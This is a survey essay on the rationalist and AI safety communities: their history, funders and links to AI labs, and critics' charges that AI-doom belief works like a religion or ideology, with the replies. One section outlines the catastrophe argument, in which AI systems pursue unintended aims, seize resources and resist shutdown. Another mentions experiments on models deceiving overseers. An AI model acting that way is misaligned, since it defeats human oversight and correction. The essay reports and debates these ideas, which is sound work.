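# The rationalist and AI safety communities: charges of panic, deference and epistemic capture, and the replies

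## Who the rationalists and the AI safety community are, and what they are accused of

The rationalist community is a network of people and institutions that grew up around LessWrong, a blog and forum whose users try to reason better and hold more accurate beliefs. It has little to do with the philosophical rationalism of Descartes. Many of its members have argued since the early 2000s that artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity. When they began, very few people in universities, companies or governments took the idea seriously. The community overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. It also overlaps with the AI safety community, which is wider than either and includes the researchers, funders and campaigners whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI.

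Critics say that the way rationalists and AI safety advocates live, argue and fund one another has produced a belief in AI catastrophe that is stronger than the evidence supports, and that governments have begun to adopt it. Defenders reply that an argument is no weaker because unusual people make it, and that events have supported the community's views.

### From a mailing list to LessWrong

In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a high school dropout who had been writing about superhuman AI since he was seventeen, posted on Extropians, an email list for people who hoped to use technology to escape the limits of human biology. One subscriber recalls, in *My recollection of how this all got started*, that Yudkowsky thought most people could not think coherently about technologies too many "shock levels" above what they already knew. He started a separate list for the most shocking material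 and called it SL4, for Shock Level Four. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. Subscribers mainly discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, and debated, among other questions, whether it would be safe by default. In July 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

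According to LessWrong's own history page, Yudkowsky grew frustrated that subscribers to the SL4 mailing list could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried without success to teach people Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far new evidence should move a belief. To apply it, you take the odds you gave a hypothesis beforehand and multiply them by how much likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Yudkowsky then worked on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to teach the skills of rationality until there was a culture that could find and train AI safety researchers without him.

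The rationalist community's founder taught rationality partly to recruit people to AI safety. Hostile readers think he taught clear thinking with the conclusion fixed in advance, while friendly readers think he saw a very hard problem and wanted competent colleagues. Both readings fit the history, and much of the later dispute is about which one fits the community's members.

The teaching began in November 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of judgement that Yudkowsky wrote with the economist Robin Hanson. According to LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky's posts were used to start a new community site, LessWrong, in early 2009, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Some of LessWrong's first users came from SL4. Yudkowsky's posts, which readers call the Sequences, are hundreds of essays on probability, cognitive bias, quantum physics, metaethics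 and AI. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) describes them as a series of daily posts that later became an edited volume, *Rationality: A-Z*. The Sequences gave the community its own vocabulary. Members "update" on evidence, and some begin a blog post with its "epistemic status", a note on how sure the writer is.

Fiction brought in many people who would never have started with the essays. Yudkowsky's serial *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* makes Harry a strict empiricist. Many chapters directed readers to LessWrong, and some asked for donations to a community charity, as Kleske (2026) recounts in *Rationalists*, a critical primer on the movement.

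From around 2013, LessWrong's best writers gradually left for their own blogs. The most widely read is Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex and now writes Astral Codex Ten. Bloom writes that LessWrong declined so far in 2015 and 2016 that some users declared it dead, and that a team under Oliver Habryka revived it in 2017. Since then, a growing share of the posts there have been about AI.

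### Institutions, donors and the AI companies

For most of its history, MIRI did mathematical research into how to build a superhuman AI that does what its makers want. In recent years its leaders concluded that the research would not be ready in time, and they turned to persuading the public and governments to stop the race to build one.

In 2012, members of the same circle set up the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which turned the Sequences into workshops. Kleske describes four-day courses costing around $3,900, in which participants write "bugs lists" of their own failings and practise "Double Crux", a method in which two people who disagree look for the one belief that would change both their minds. Kleske also regards the workshops as a way to recruit people for AI safety jobs at MIRI and the large AI companies. The community's physical centre is Lighthaven, a former hotel in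 Berkeley where it holds conferences and retreats.

Early effective altruists, by contrast, started by comparing charities, often ones that fight malaria or poverty, by how much good each dollar did. The same reasoning led some of them to AI. A donor who counts future generations will care a great deal about even a modest chance of human extinction, and in 2015 hardly anyone was funding work on that risk from AI. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, scores causes by their importance, how little money they already attract, and how much additional money would help.

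Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. When it announced the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) wrote that Tuna and Moskovitz had given over $4 billion through it across all causes, and that from 2015 it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". Supporters read that phrase as foresight, while critics can quote it as evidence that one couple's money shaped a whole field. Another major donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, stopped giving when his exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

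The community has ties to the leading AI companies, the same companies it accuses of endangering everyone. Yudkowsky hosted an annual AI conference with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. According to LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, Demis Hassabis met Thiel there and secured his backing for DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to AI safety, invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, has worked on AI safety there, and TIME reported that he had started an internal AGI group with around 600 members, about a quarter of the staff.

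A group that included Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015, in part because they feared what Google, which by then owned DeepMind, might do with AGI on its own. Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2021, a group of OpenAI staff who had left over disagreements, including about safety, founded Anthropic. Tallinn and Moskovitz were among its first investors.

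The rationalists and their donors supplied the three companies with introductions, early money, some of the staff and a set of worries. Kleske's conclusion that all three trace their "intellectual DNA" to the rationalists is too strong. Hassabis came from neuroscience and video games, and the technical methods behind all three companies came out of university and corporate laboratories that had no interest in LessWrong.

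### The argument for catastrophe

The basic argument runs as follows. AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly every intellectual task, and no known law limits machine ability to the human level. Engineers train such a system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing its aims line by line, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what it will pursue in situations unlike those in training. A system that behaves well in tests may therefore have aims its makers never intended. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve after being switched off, so a capable system has reason to gather power and resist shutdown even if it bears people no malice. Humans who oppose a far more capable system will probably lose, and they will not get a second attempt. Competition between companies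 and between countries pushes developers to go ahead before anyone knows how to prevent this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought a version of the argument to a wide public in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave it in its starkest form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

People who broadly accept the argument disagree widely about how likely its conclusion is. They call a person's stated probability of such a catastrophe a "p(doom)". Fifty-nine people who attended a summit for leaders in the field in early 2026 gave probabilities from 5% to 95% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100, with a median of 25%. The question combined two different outcomes, and one respondent who saw permanent disempowerment as a significant possibility put extinction below 10%. The organisers had invited people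 who already worked on such risks, so the figures show the range of opinion among people worried about them and can't be used to estimate what experts in general think.

People who worry about AI also don't all fear the same thing. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many of them thought the main threat was a takeover by AI with the wrong aims, but the interviewer found more opposition to that view than expected. At the 2026 summit, 43 of the 59 wanted more effort on a different danger, that a small group of people might use AI to seize power.

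### Who belongs

Nobody keeps a list of who belongs to these communities. A volunteer-run census of LessWrong users at the end of 2024 received 279 responses and asked people whether they considered themselves members of several related communities.

| Community | Yes | Sort of | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 45.5% | 42.4% | 12.1% |
| Slate Star Codex / Astral Codex Ten | 33.1% | 38.0% | 28.9% |
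| Effective altruism | 26.0% | 30.6% | 43.4% |
| AI alignment | 23.8% | 28.8% | 47.3% |

Even among people who cared enough to fill in a long questionnaire about LessWrong, more than half did not give a plain yes when asked if they belonged to it, and close to half did not count themselves part of the AI alignment community at all. (Alignment is the problem of making an AI's aims match its makers' intentions.) The respondents' average age was 32, and 92% recorded their sex at birth as male. About half lived in the United States, and more than half worked or studied in computing. About 41% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences.

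Critics often describe a closed world of group houses, workshops and jobs for friends. That world exists, but most respondents are not part of it. About 65% never attend meetups, 91% have never been to a CFAR-style workshop, and 81% have never found a job or an employee through the community. The sample is small and over-represents enthusiasts (27% had written a post that reached the front page), so the ordinary reader's ties are probably even looser. But the survey cannot rule out a tight inner circle. A few hundred people in Berkeley who live, work and sleep together could shape the culture for everyone else and barely affect the percentages.

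A much larger readership surrounds LessWrong. The *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), from Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten, had 5,975 respondents. In *Rat Traps*, Sheon Han disputes the community's libertarian reputation, citing the previous year's survey, in which about 20% of Alexander's readers called themselves libertarian, compared with 35% liberal and 30% social democratic.

People who work in AI safety professionally are another distinct group. About 1,100 people worked in the field full time in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. A little over half of the 2025 group did technical research. Many of the newcomers have never read the Sequences, and others want the movement to leave its origins behind entirely. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field may need a broader base to get what it wants, and opens with a street protest against the AI race outside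 Anthropic's San Francisco office.

### The terms of the dispute

People on both sides of the argument call the fear of AI a "meme". Richard Dawkins coined the word in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture, such as a tune, a catchphrase or an idea, that spreads from mind to mind by imitation, much as a gene spreads through bodies. A meme may spread because it is true and useful, because it is frightening, or because people gain status by repeating it. Calling AI doom a meme therefore describes how the idea spreads and doesn't imply that it is false, since the idea that germs cause disease is a meme in the same sense.

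Deference means adopting a belief because someone you trust holds it, without having checked the reasons. Everyone does this, and they are usually right to, but it can make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. If ten people each put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, but nine of them took the figure from the tenth, a listener has only one judgement to go on. Rationalists therefore ask each other for an "independent impression", meaning what a person would believe if they set aside the opinions of others. In an information cascade, one person after another follows those before them and ignores their own evidence.

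In sociology, a moral panic is a burst of public alarm out of proportion to the threat. Stanley Cohen made the term famous in 1972 with a study of how British newspapers, courts and politicians reacted to seaside scuffles between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. The term is hard to apply to AI because showing that alarm is out of proportion requires a separate estimate of the danger, and the two sides disagree about how large the danger is.

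The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguished epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which people usually confuse. Members of an epistemic bubble do not hear other voices, perhaps because all their friends read the same blogs. Members of an echo chamber may hear those voices but have learned to distrust them. A rationalist who has never come across the academic literature on AI's present harms is in a bubble, and a good reading list might be enough to fix that. One who has read that literature and dismissed it, believing that such critics never argue in good faith, is closer to being in an echo chamber. More reading will not help that person and may make matters worse, since each new attack from outside looks like further proof that outsiders are hostile.

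"Epistemic capture" can refer to a person or an institution, and writers switch between the two senses. A person is captured when their group's assumptions determine what they treat as known, so that they no longer consider contrary evidence. Han complains of a milder "community capture", in which members put effort into clever but silly causes because other members reward it. A public body, such as a ministry or a regulator, is captured when it adopts one group's assumptions in the same way, usually because that group supplies its advisers, research or money. This second sense is modeled on regulatory capture, the economists' term for an agency that ends up serving the industry it oversees. Evidence for one kind of capture is not evidence for the other, because a group whose members think for themselves might still crowd everyone else out of a government office, and a group whose members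 are captured might have no influence on policy.

### The charges and the people who make them

Critics make four main charges.

1. The community spreads a fear of AI that is out of proportion to the evidence, and the fear harms its own members and misleads the public.
2. Members take their beliefs about AI from a few prominent figures, Yudkowsky above all, while telling themselves that they worked them out independently.
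3. Members dismiss outsiders, including academics with relevant expertise, as people who have not understood the argument.
4. Through its donors, its think tanks and its placement of staff, the community has gained an influence over governments that its numbers and its evidence do not justify.

The critics differ in their politics and their complaints. On the left, scholars such as Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL for a family of ideologies they believe underlie the pursuit of AGI, think talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI companies are doing now. On the right, technology investors and politicians see the community as a wealthy lobby for regulation that would hold back American industry. Some academic computer scientists find the extinction scenario far-fetched, and some scholars of religion and technology study the community as they would any other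 close-knit group.

The community also criticises itself at length. The Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work, has a page of complaints against the movement, including that LessWrong is a cult led by Yudkowsky, that he is very confident about work he does outside mainstream academia, and that members value reasoning over observation. The page also covers the derision over Roko's basilisk, a LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help build it.

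Han enjoyed reading the rationalists for years before they began to bore him, but he never joined them. He writes that the community, which prided itself on having no hive mind, now has its own kind of piety, with Scott Alexander as a father figure whose approval everyone craves. He proposes calling it a "fandom" and thinks "cult" is the wrong word.

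## The charge that belief in AI doom works like a religion

Han settled on "fandom", but other critics compare the community to a religion, particularly one that expects the world to end soon. Most of these critics argue that people came to believe in AI catastrophe much as earlier people came to believe in the Last Judgement, through fear, hope and the company of other believers, and that an outsider may therefore discount the belief without answering every point in its favour.

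The version of the charge that people still share is Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk that Maciej Cegłowski, the programmer behind the bookmarking site Pinboard, gave to web developers in Zagreb. The talk attacks Bostrom's book of the same name and is subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". Boing Boing published a new write-up of it in June, *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026).

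### Strangers at the door

Cegłowski imagines people in robes coming to your door and telling you that a UFO will visit Earth in two years. You question them for an hour and can't find a flaw in their case. What he calls the inside view judges an argument on its merits, so on that view you should now believe them. On the outside view, you notice the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and you conclude that they are a cult.

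Cegłowski, who made the best-known attack on rationalist beliefs about AI, relies mainly on the outside view because he admits that believers in superintelligence, many of them very clever, can out-argue him. He used to listen to a radio host interview conspiracy theorists while driving home through Vermont at night, and would arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He takes his remedy from Scott Alexander, a rationalist. As a young man, Alexander found each crackpot history he read convincing until he read the rebuttal, and he concluded that he could not trust his own feeling of being convinced.

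Cegłowski also makes inside-view objections. He argues that superior intelligence does not guarantee control, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and that an AI may struggle to improve itself, just as a neurosurgeon could not become more skilled by operating on their own brain. Some of his objections are now out of date. He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because nobody could test it with the technology of 2016. Researchers now run experiments on whether existing models deceive their overseers or resist shutdown. The results can't settle what a far more capable system would do, but researchers no longer have to rely on reasoning alone.

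The religious argument does not depend on those objections. Spelled out, it has four steps.

1. Belief in AI catastrophe has the parts of an apocalyptic religion: a prophet, scriptures, an approaching end, a promise of salvation and a small group who understand what is coming.
2. People have believed in many such endings for reasons that had little to do with evidence. The belief gave them company, a purpose and an answer to death.
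3. Those reasons are enough to explain why AI doom convinces people, so their conviction tells an outsider little about whether it is true.
4. An outsider who cannot check the technical case should give it roughly the weight that other predictions of the end deserve, which is very little.

The argument requires only that clever people would believe in AI doom whether or not it was true. This makes it more careful than the slogan "it's just a religion", since it can hold even if the belief is correct.

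### How well the parts match

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the world as it is, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings into purified bodies fit to live there. He found all three in popular science books on robotics and AI. On the website AI and Faith, he calls the match "perfect", especially with the Protestant visions common in "rapture ready" parts of America.

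But Geraci's definition fits optimists better than doomers. In a book excerpt published by the Indian news site ThePrint, he distinguishes apocalyptic belief, in which the end of this world leads to a better one, from stories in which the world simply ends. Hollywood disaster films are the second kind, and so, by his test, is the plain belief that AI will kill everyone. The definition fits the futurist Ray Kurzweil much better. He predicted a "singularity" in 2045, when people would become immortal and spread intelligence through the universe, and The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* reports that one critic called it "the Rapture of the Nerds".

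In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker connects the fear of AI doom to the hope of salvation. According to a review by the political scientist Henry Farrell, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025), Becker shows that Yudkowsky and his peers expect perfect health and immortality if people get AI right, and extinction if they get it wrong. Becker calls this an "ideology of technological salvation".

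| Feature | What critics point to | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Prophet | Yudkowsky, self-taught, who gave the warning decades before most people would listen | He and Soares put the odds of catastrophe above 95% if anyone builds superintelligence; many members think that far too high |
| Scripture | The Sequences and the Harry Potter serial | Only about 41% of those who answered LessWrong's own census had read all or nearly all the Sequences |
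| End date | Kurzweil's 2045, and forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive | Most forecasters give a spread of probabilities and move it as evidence comes in |
| Salvation | Aligned AI that cures death and fills the galaxy with life | Many people who fear AI have no interest in immortality or space |
| Elect | The few who understand the danger and work on it | They would die along with everyone else |

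The comparison with religion is weakest on the idea of an elect. In the religions critics have in mind, believers fare better than unbelievers at the end of the world, which gives people a selfish reason to join. An AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who had predicted it. Roko's basilisk is the exception, since it threatens only people who knew about the future AI and failed to help create it, and that may be why critics like to cite it. People might still join for company and purpose, but they also join political parties and laboratories for those reasons.

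*The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Singler and Watts, 2024) compares AI research itself to a millenarian movement, one that awaits a transformed world, because its goal of matching human intelligence always seems to lie in the future. That described the field fairly for half a century, but it fits less well now that companies sell systems that can do many of the tasks researchers once used to define the goal.

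Becker's complaint is partly political. He thinks people who expect technology to solve everything once AI is safe stop looking at the physical limits and hard choices that politics has to deal with. Farrell agrees, but he also calls the believers far from stupid and mostly sincere, and suggests that their faith may have helped fund real advances. He compares them to the Calvinists, whose fear of damnation, according to Max Weber, drove them to work hard and save the capital on which the modern economy grew.

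### The Secular Solstice

Critics who liken the rationalist community to a religion can point to its midwinter festival, the Secular Solstice. It began in 2011, when a web developer named Raymond Arnold and 19 friends crowded into a New York apartment lit by oil lamps, plasma balls and lightsabers. Arnold, who had left Catholicism for humanism, wanted a tradition that suited his new view of the world. He hoped that atheists everywhere would adopt it, but it has remained largely a rationalist holiday. Each year's songs and speeches move from light into darkness and back.

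The Berkeley ceremony of 6 December 2025 filled a 490-seat music hall. Royster reports in *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday* that staff of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and MIRI were on the guest list. The evening opened with Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life", with a live band and a 28-person choir named after Thomas Bayes. The organisers gradually dimmed the chandeliers as the material grew darker. Arnold then sat on the edge of the stage and said, his voice breaking, that he didn't think "we're gonna make it". He thought it might be the last Solstice.

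The lights then came slowly back up. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, read an adaptation of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on living under the threat of the atomic bomb, in which people are teaching, singing and playing with children when the AI comes. Yudkowsky got up from his seat and said that "going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue". The audience finished with a song about humanity leaving a dying sun. Some of them went on to a party at Lighthaven, which *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (The New York Times, 2025) had called a "temple" four months earlier.

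The software engineer Ian Duncan uses this scene to introduce the whole community in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026). He calls Solstice the movement's main feast day, notes that Arnold has earnestly described himself as a "village priest", and uses chapter titles such as "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles". The essay appeared on 16 September 2026, eight days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the people building AI really believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By Duncan's account, Coxon's post drew more than a hundred million views within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that he put the odds above one in ten within ten years.

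Duncan argues that the public cannot weigh such a warning without knowing the people who give it. He describes a social scene in which friendships, love affairs and funding are tied to the same institutions, and he connects it to groups that turned coercive or violent. His demand for scrutiny is reasonable wherever AI researchers ask the public to take their word for something. But Coxon had spent three years training large models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and left two months before his shares vested. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, though it can't show that he was right, since people have made greater sacrifices for false religions.

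Arnold's account makes the ceremony look less like a profession of faith. In *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* (2025), he writes that he wanted to help people grieve in advance for something they might fear, without asking anyone to share his belief. He guessed that fewer than a quarter of the audience were as pessimistic as he was. He held three rehearsals, tried to invite people who would dislike the theme, and changed speeches in response. Afterwards he sent out a feedback form and offered refunds. He also wrote that repeating such a dark Solstice every year would be a bad mistake.

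One attendee replied to Arnold's post that he had gone home angry and sad, and called the experience "depression as a service". Someone who had not attended complained that the festival gave people status for being vulnerable and sad in public. Arnold conceded that this was a real concern.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who was also there, shares Arnold's pessimism. In *Little Echo*, Mowshowitz (2025) writes that humanity is not the favourite and loses by default, yet he kept hearing a football slogan in his head throughout, "I believe that we will win". He keeps his estimate of the odds separate from the chant that gets him back to work, which a believer in the ordinary sense would not do, though a hostile reader might still take the chant for faith.

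### Vast stakes and tiny probabilities

Cegłowski calls "enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities" the hallmark of AI alarmism. The reasoning he objects to is easy to reproduce. Suppose a donor has $1 million, and malaria nets save one life for every $5,000. The nets would save 200 people. Suppose also that humanity, if it survives, will go on to produce 10^16 more lives, a figure Bostrom reached by imagining a billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years. Now someone offers the donor an AI safety project that would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. The expected gain is

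10^16 × 10^-9 = 10^7 lives.

Ten million lives is 50,000 times what the nets would save. Even if the donor suspects the project's backers of exaggerating a thousandfold, the estimate is still 10,000 lives. The nets would save more lives only if the project lowered the risk by less than 200 in 10^16, or one in 50 trillion. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so in practice no evidence about the project could make the donor choose the nets.

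The standard objection is called Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's wager that an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth betting on God however unlikely it is that God exists. Yudkowsky coined the name in 2007. In his story, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if you refuse, to use powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginably large number of people. You are almost sure he is lying. But if you put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a trillion, he can threaten far more than a trillion people, and if you lower the chance, he can raise the number. Anyone who multiplies stakes by probabilities must pay him, and must also pay anyone else who makes a large enough threat. Philosophers disagree about how to avoid this conclusion. Some would ignore probabilities below a certain size, some would limit how much any outcome can count, and others would say that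 a threat becomes less credible as its size grows.

The community replies that its probabilities are not tiny. At the 2026 summit of AI safety leaders, the median estimate was a 25% chance of extinction or a permanent loss of control. Arnold puts the chance of catastrophe above 50%. Hubinger's estimate of one in ten implies an expected loss of 800 million of the 8 billion people now alive, without counting future people. In 2013, Yudkowsky disowned the argument from tiny probabilities and said that the case for working on existential risk should not rest on it.

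This answers Cegłowski only in part, because the chance of catastrophe differs from the chance that a particular donor can prevent it. Even if the first is 10%, the second may be tiny. The community's case still holds over a wide range of probabilities, though. A $1 million project that lowered the risk by one in a million would save 8,000 present lives in expectation, 40 times as many as the nets. It would break even with the nets at about one in 40 million, which is roughly the chance that a single vote decides an American presidential election, and voting is not usually considered a case of Pascal's mugging. All this assumes that the chance of catastrophe is near 10%. If it is one in a billion, Cegłowski's complaint stands, because the case for the project then depends on counting the vast future population.

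### What Yudkowsky wrote about cults

Yudkowsky anticipated the accusation in "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult", an essay of December 2007. He argued that even a good cause with no hidden flaw can become cultish, because its members are human, and that groups drift towards flattering insiders and hating outsiders unless they constantly work against it. He thought it more useful to ask how cultish a group is, and in what respects, than whether it is a cult.

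In "Cultish Countercultishness", written the same month, he pointed out that the usual lists of warning signs also describe political parties and companies. He thought that people who nervously ask whether a group is a cult often want reassurance, and would do better to examine its ideas and conduct. The advice is sound, but convenient for the founder of an unusual group. A member who has read both essays may feel protected by them and dismiss the next outsider's worry as naive.

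A more general answer is that a belief can look religious and still be true. Cegłowski's opening example supports this. In 1945 physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety, and the result did not depend on their temperaments or social lives. Cegłowski adds that they could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well, but nobody has comparable laws for machine intelligence. That should make people less sure of the doomers' conclusion, but it also means nobody can offer the reassurance that the physicists could.

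The fourth step of the religious argument gives AI doom the same weight as other predictions of the end, so it depends on which predictions count as similar. AI doom seems hopelessly implausible when grouped with the predictions of sects awaiting a flood, but much more plausible when grouped with engineers' warnings about machines they are building. Coxon and Hubinger belong with the engineers at least as much as with the sects. The long record of failed doomsday predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

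The comparison is more useful for understanding how people hold the belief. Cegłowski observed that enthusiasts gain credibility with one another by having more outlandish ideas. Arnold warns organisers against using a ritual with a "somewhat-hypnotic arc" to shape what people think. Someone whose friends, housemates and employer all expect catastrophe would have a lot to lose by changing their mind. None of this bears on what an AI will do, but it means that agreement among people with these ties and shared rituals is weaker evidence than the same number of separate judgements would be. On the other side, about five people urged a practising Christian who worked at an AI safety office to attend an earlier Berkeley Solstice because they wanted that person's opinion. The Christian then posted a review, *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, where the community would read it. The review rejects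 the event's overarching narrative.

### When the flood did not come

Critics often cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) to show how believers respond when the world does not end. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter wrote it after secretly joining a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens sent her messages. She predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Neither came. According to the book, members who had previously shunned new recruits held on to their belief and began seeking converts. If believers behave this way, rationalists are unlikely to give up their belief in AI doom just because the world has not ended.

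Kelly (2025) argues in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, after examining Festinger's newly unsealed papers, that the story is largely false. Martin's followers had sought converts for months before the flood was due. They wrote to magazines, planned a book and tried to persuade visiting teenagers, telling them that only 144,000 people would be saved. The researchers also did much to sustain the belief. Riecken let the group revere him as "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to appear, he scoffed at Martin's first explanation and walked out, then returned to announce that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message that the group's goodness had called off the flood only after his return, and that message became the book's main evidence that the believers had grown more committed.

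The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had never really expected a saucer to pick her up, and none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings describes or defends the prophecy. Kelly also cites studies of Pentecostals, Baha'is and Jehovah's Witnesses in which a failed prediction did not lead to a burst of recruiting, and in several cases weakened conviction or made recruiting harder. He suggests that scholars may have missed this pattern because groups that survive a failed prophecy are easier to find and study than groups that collapse.

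In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas says that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting, since Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. He also doubts that a flawed study does much to weaken the wider theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with events.

Yudkowsky had relied on the same book in his 2007 essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", in which he argued that after a disappointment the doubters leave first and those who remain become more extreme. A LessWrong post, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, pointed out that Kelly's findings should affect that argument.

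Despite their dispute, Kelly and Gulyas agree that Martin gave up her prediction of a flood but kept believing in aliens. The outlook behind a dated prediction may last for decades after the prediction fails. Most people who fear AI have never named a specific day for the catastrophe, so they could drop one forecast after another and still expect it.

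## The charge that AI doom serves an ideology or a business interest

The comparison with religion is about why people believe in AI catastrophe, while other critics ask who benefits from that belief. Some say that the fear of superhuman AI and the drive to build it come from a single ideology with roots in eugenics. Some say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Others say that companies warn of catastrophe to sell their products or to obtain rules that keep competitors out.

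Critics often claim both that AI doom serves an ideology and that it serves a business interest. Wallens (2026) argues in *Red Lines* that tech industrialists' warnings about rogue AI conceal reactionary aims. But the two claims need different evidence, because a company could profit from a warning with no ideology behind it, and a person who fully accepts the ideology could lose money as a result.

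### Seven ideologies in one acronym

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Émile Torres is a philosopher who spent 2009 to 2019 in the movement they now attack, as Torres (2026) recounts in *The Media Is Failing Us*. In April 2024 the two published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the journal First Monday. They asked why so many organisations are trying to build AGI and, according to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, concluded that the values behind much of the effort come from the twentieth-century British and American eugenics movement.

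In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation between the two, Torres says they coined the acronym to save space. Whenever their draft mentioned Nick Bostrom, they had to add that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity, worked closely with a leading Cosmist, had ties to the rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. They had to do the same for other people in the paper.

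The non-profit Globaia has published an outline of the paper that lists the seven ideologies and some of the evidence against each.

| Ideology | Central belief | Evidence that Gebru and Torres cite |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to get better minds and far longer lives | Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962 |
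| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit, helped by free markets | In 1996, leading figures on the movement's email list ranked races by intelligence |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will bring a sudden break in human history | In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people have more children, as an existential risk |
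| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel, its main modern author, wanted to build a "transhuman AGI" |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Members dwell on IQ, and leading ones approvingly cite Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and IQ |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation can show how to do the most good | The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a score for rating people that took off points for an average IQ |
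| Longtermism | Shaping the far future matters more than nearly anything happening today | Bostrom wrote that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind" |

The paper's historical argument begins with Francis Galton, who founded eugenics in the nineteenth century. He and his followers wanted people with traits they admired to have more children and everyone else to have fewer. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) explains that Gebru and Torres distinguish this first wave from a second, which began once biotechnology made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. Second-wave eugenicists say they do not share the first wave's prejudices. Gebru and Torres doubt this. They point out that first-wave eugenicists developed transhumanism, and they find the same prejudices in the movement today.

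Doomers and AI enthusiasts both belong to the bundle. Torres argued in Truthdig that the two camps want the same future, in which people become digital, live for ever and colonise space, and that they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, one of the most vocal enthusiasts, for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile (Torres, 2023, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*).

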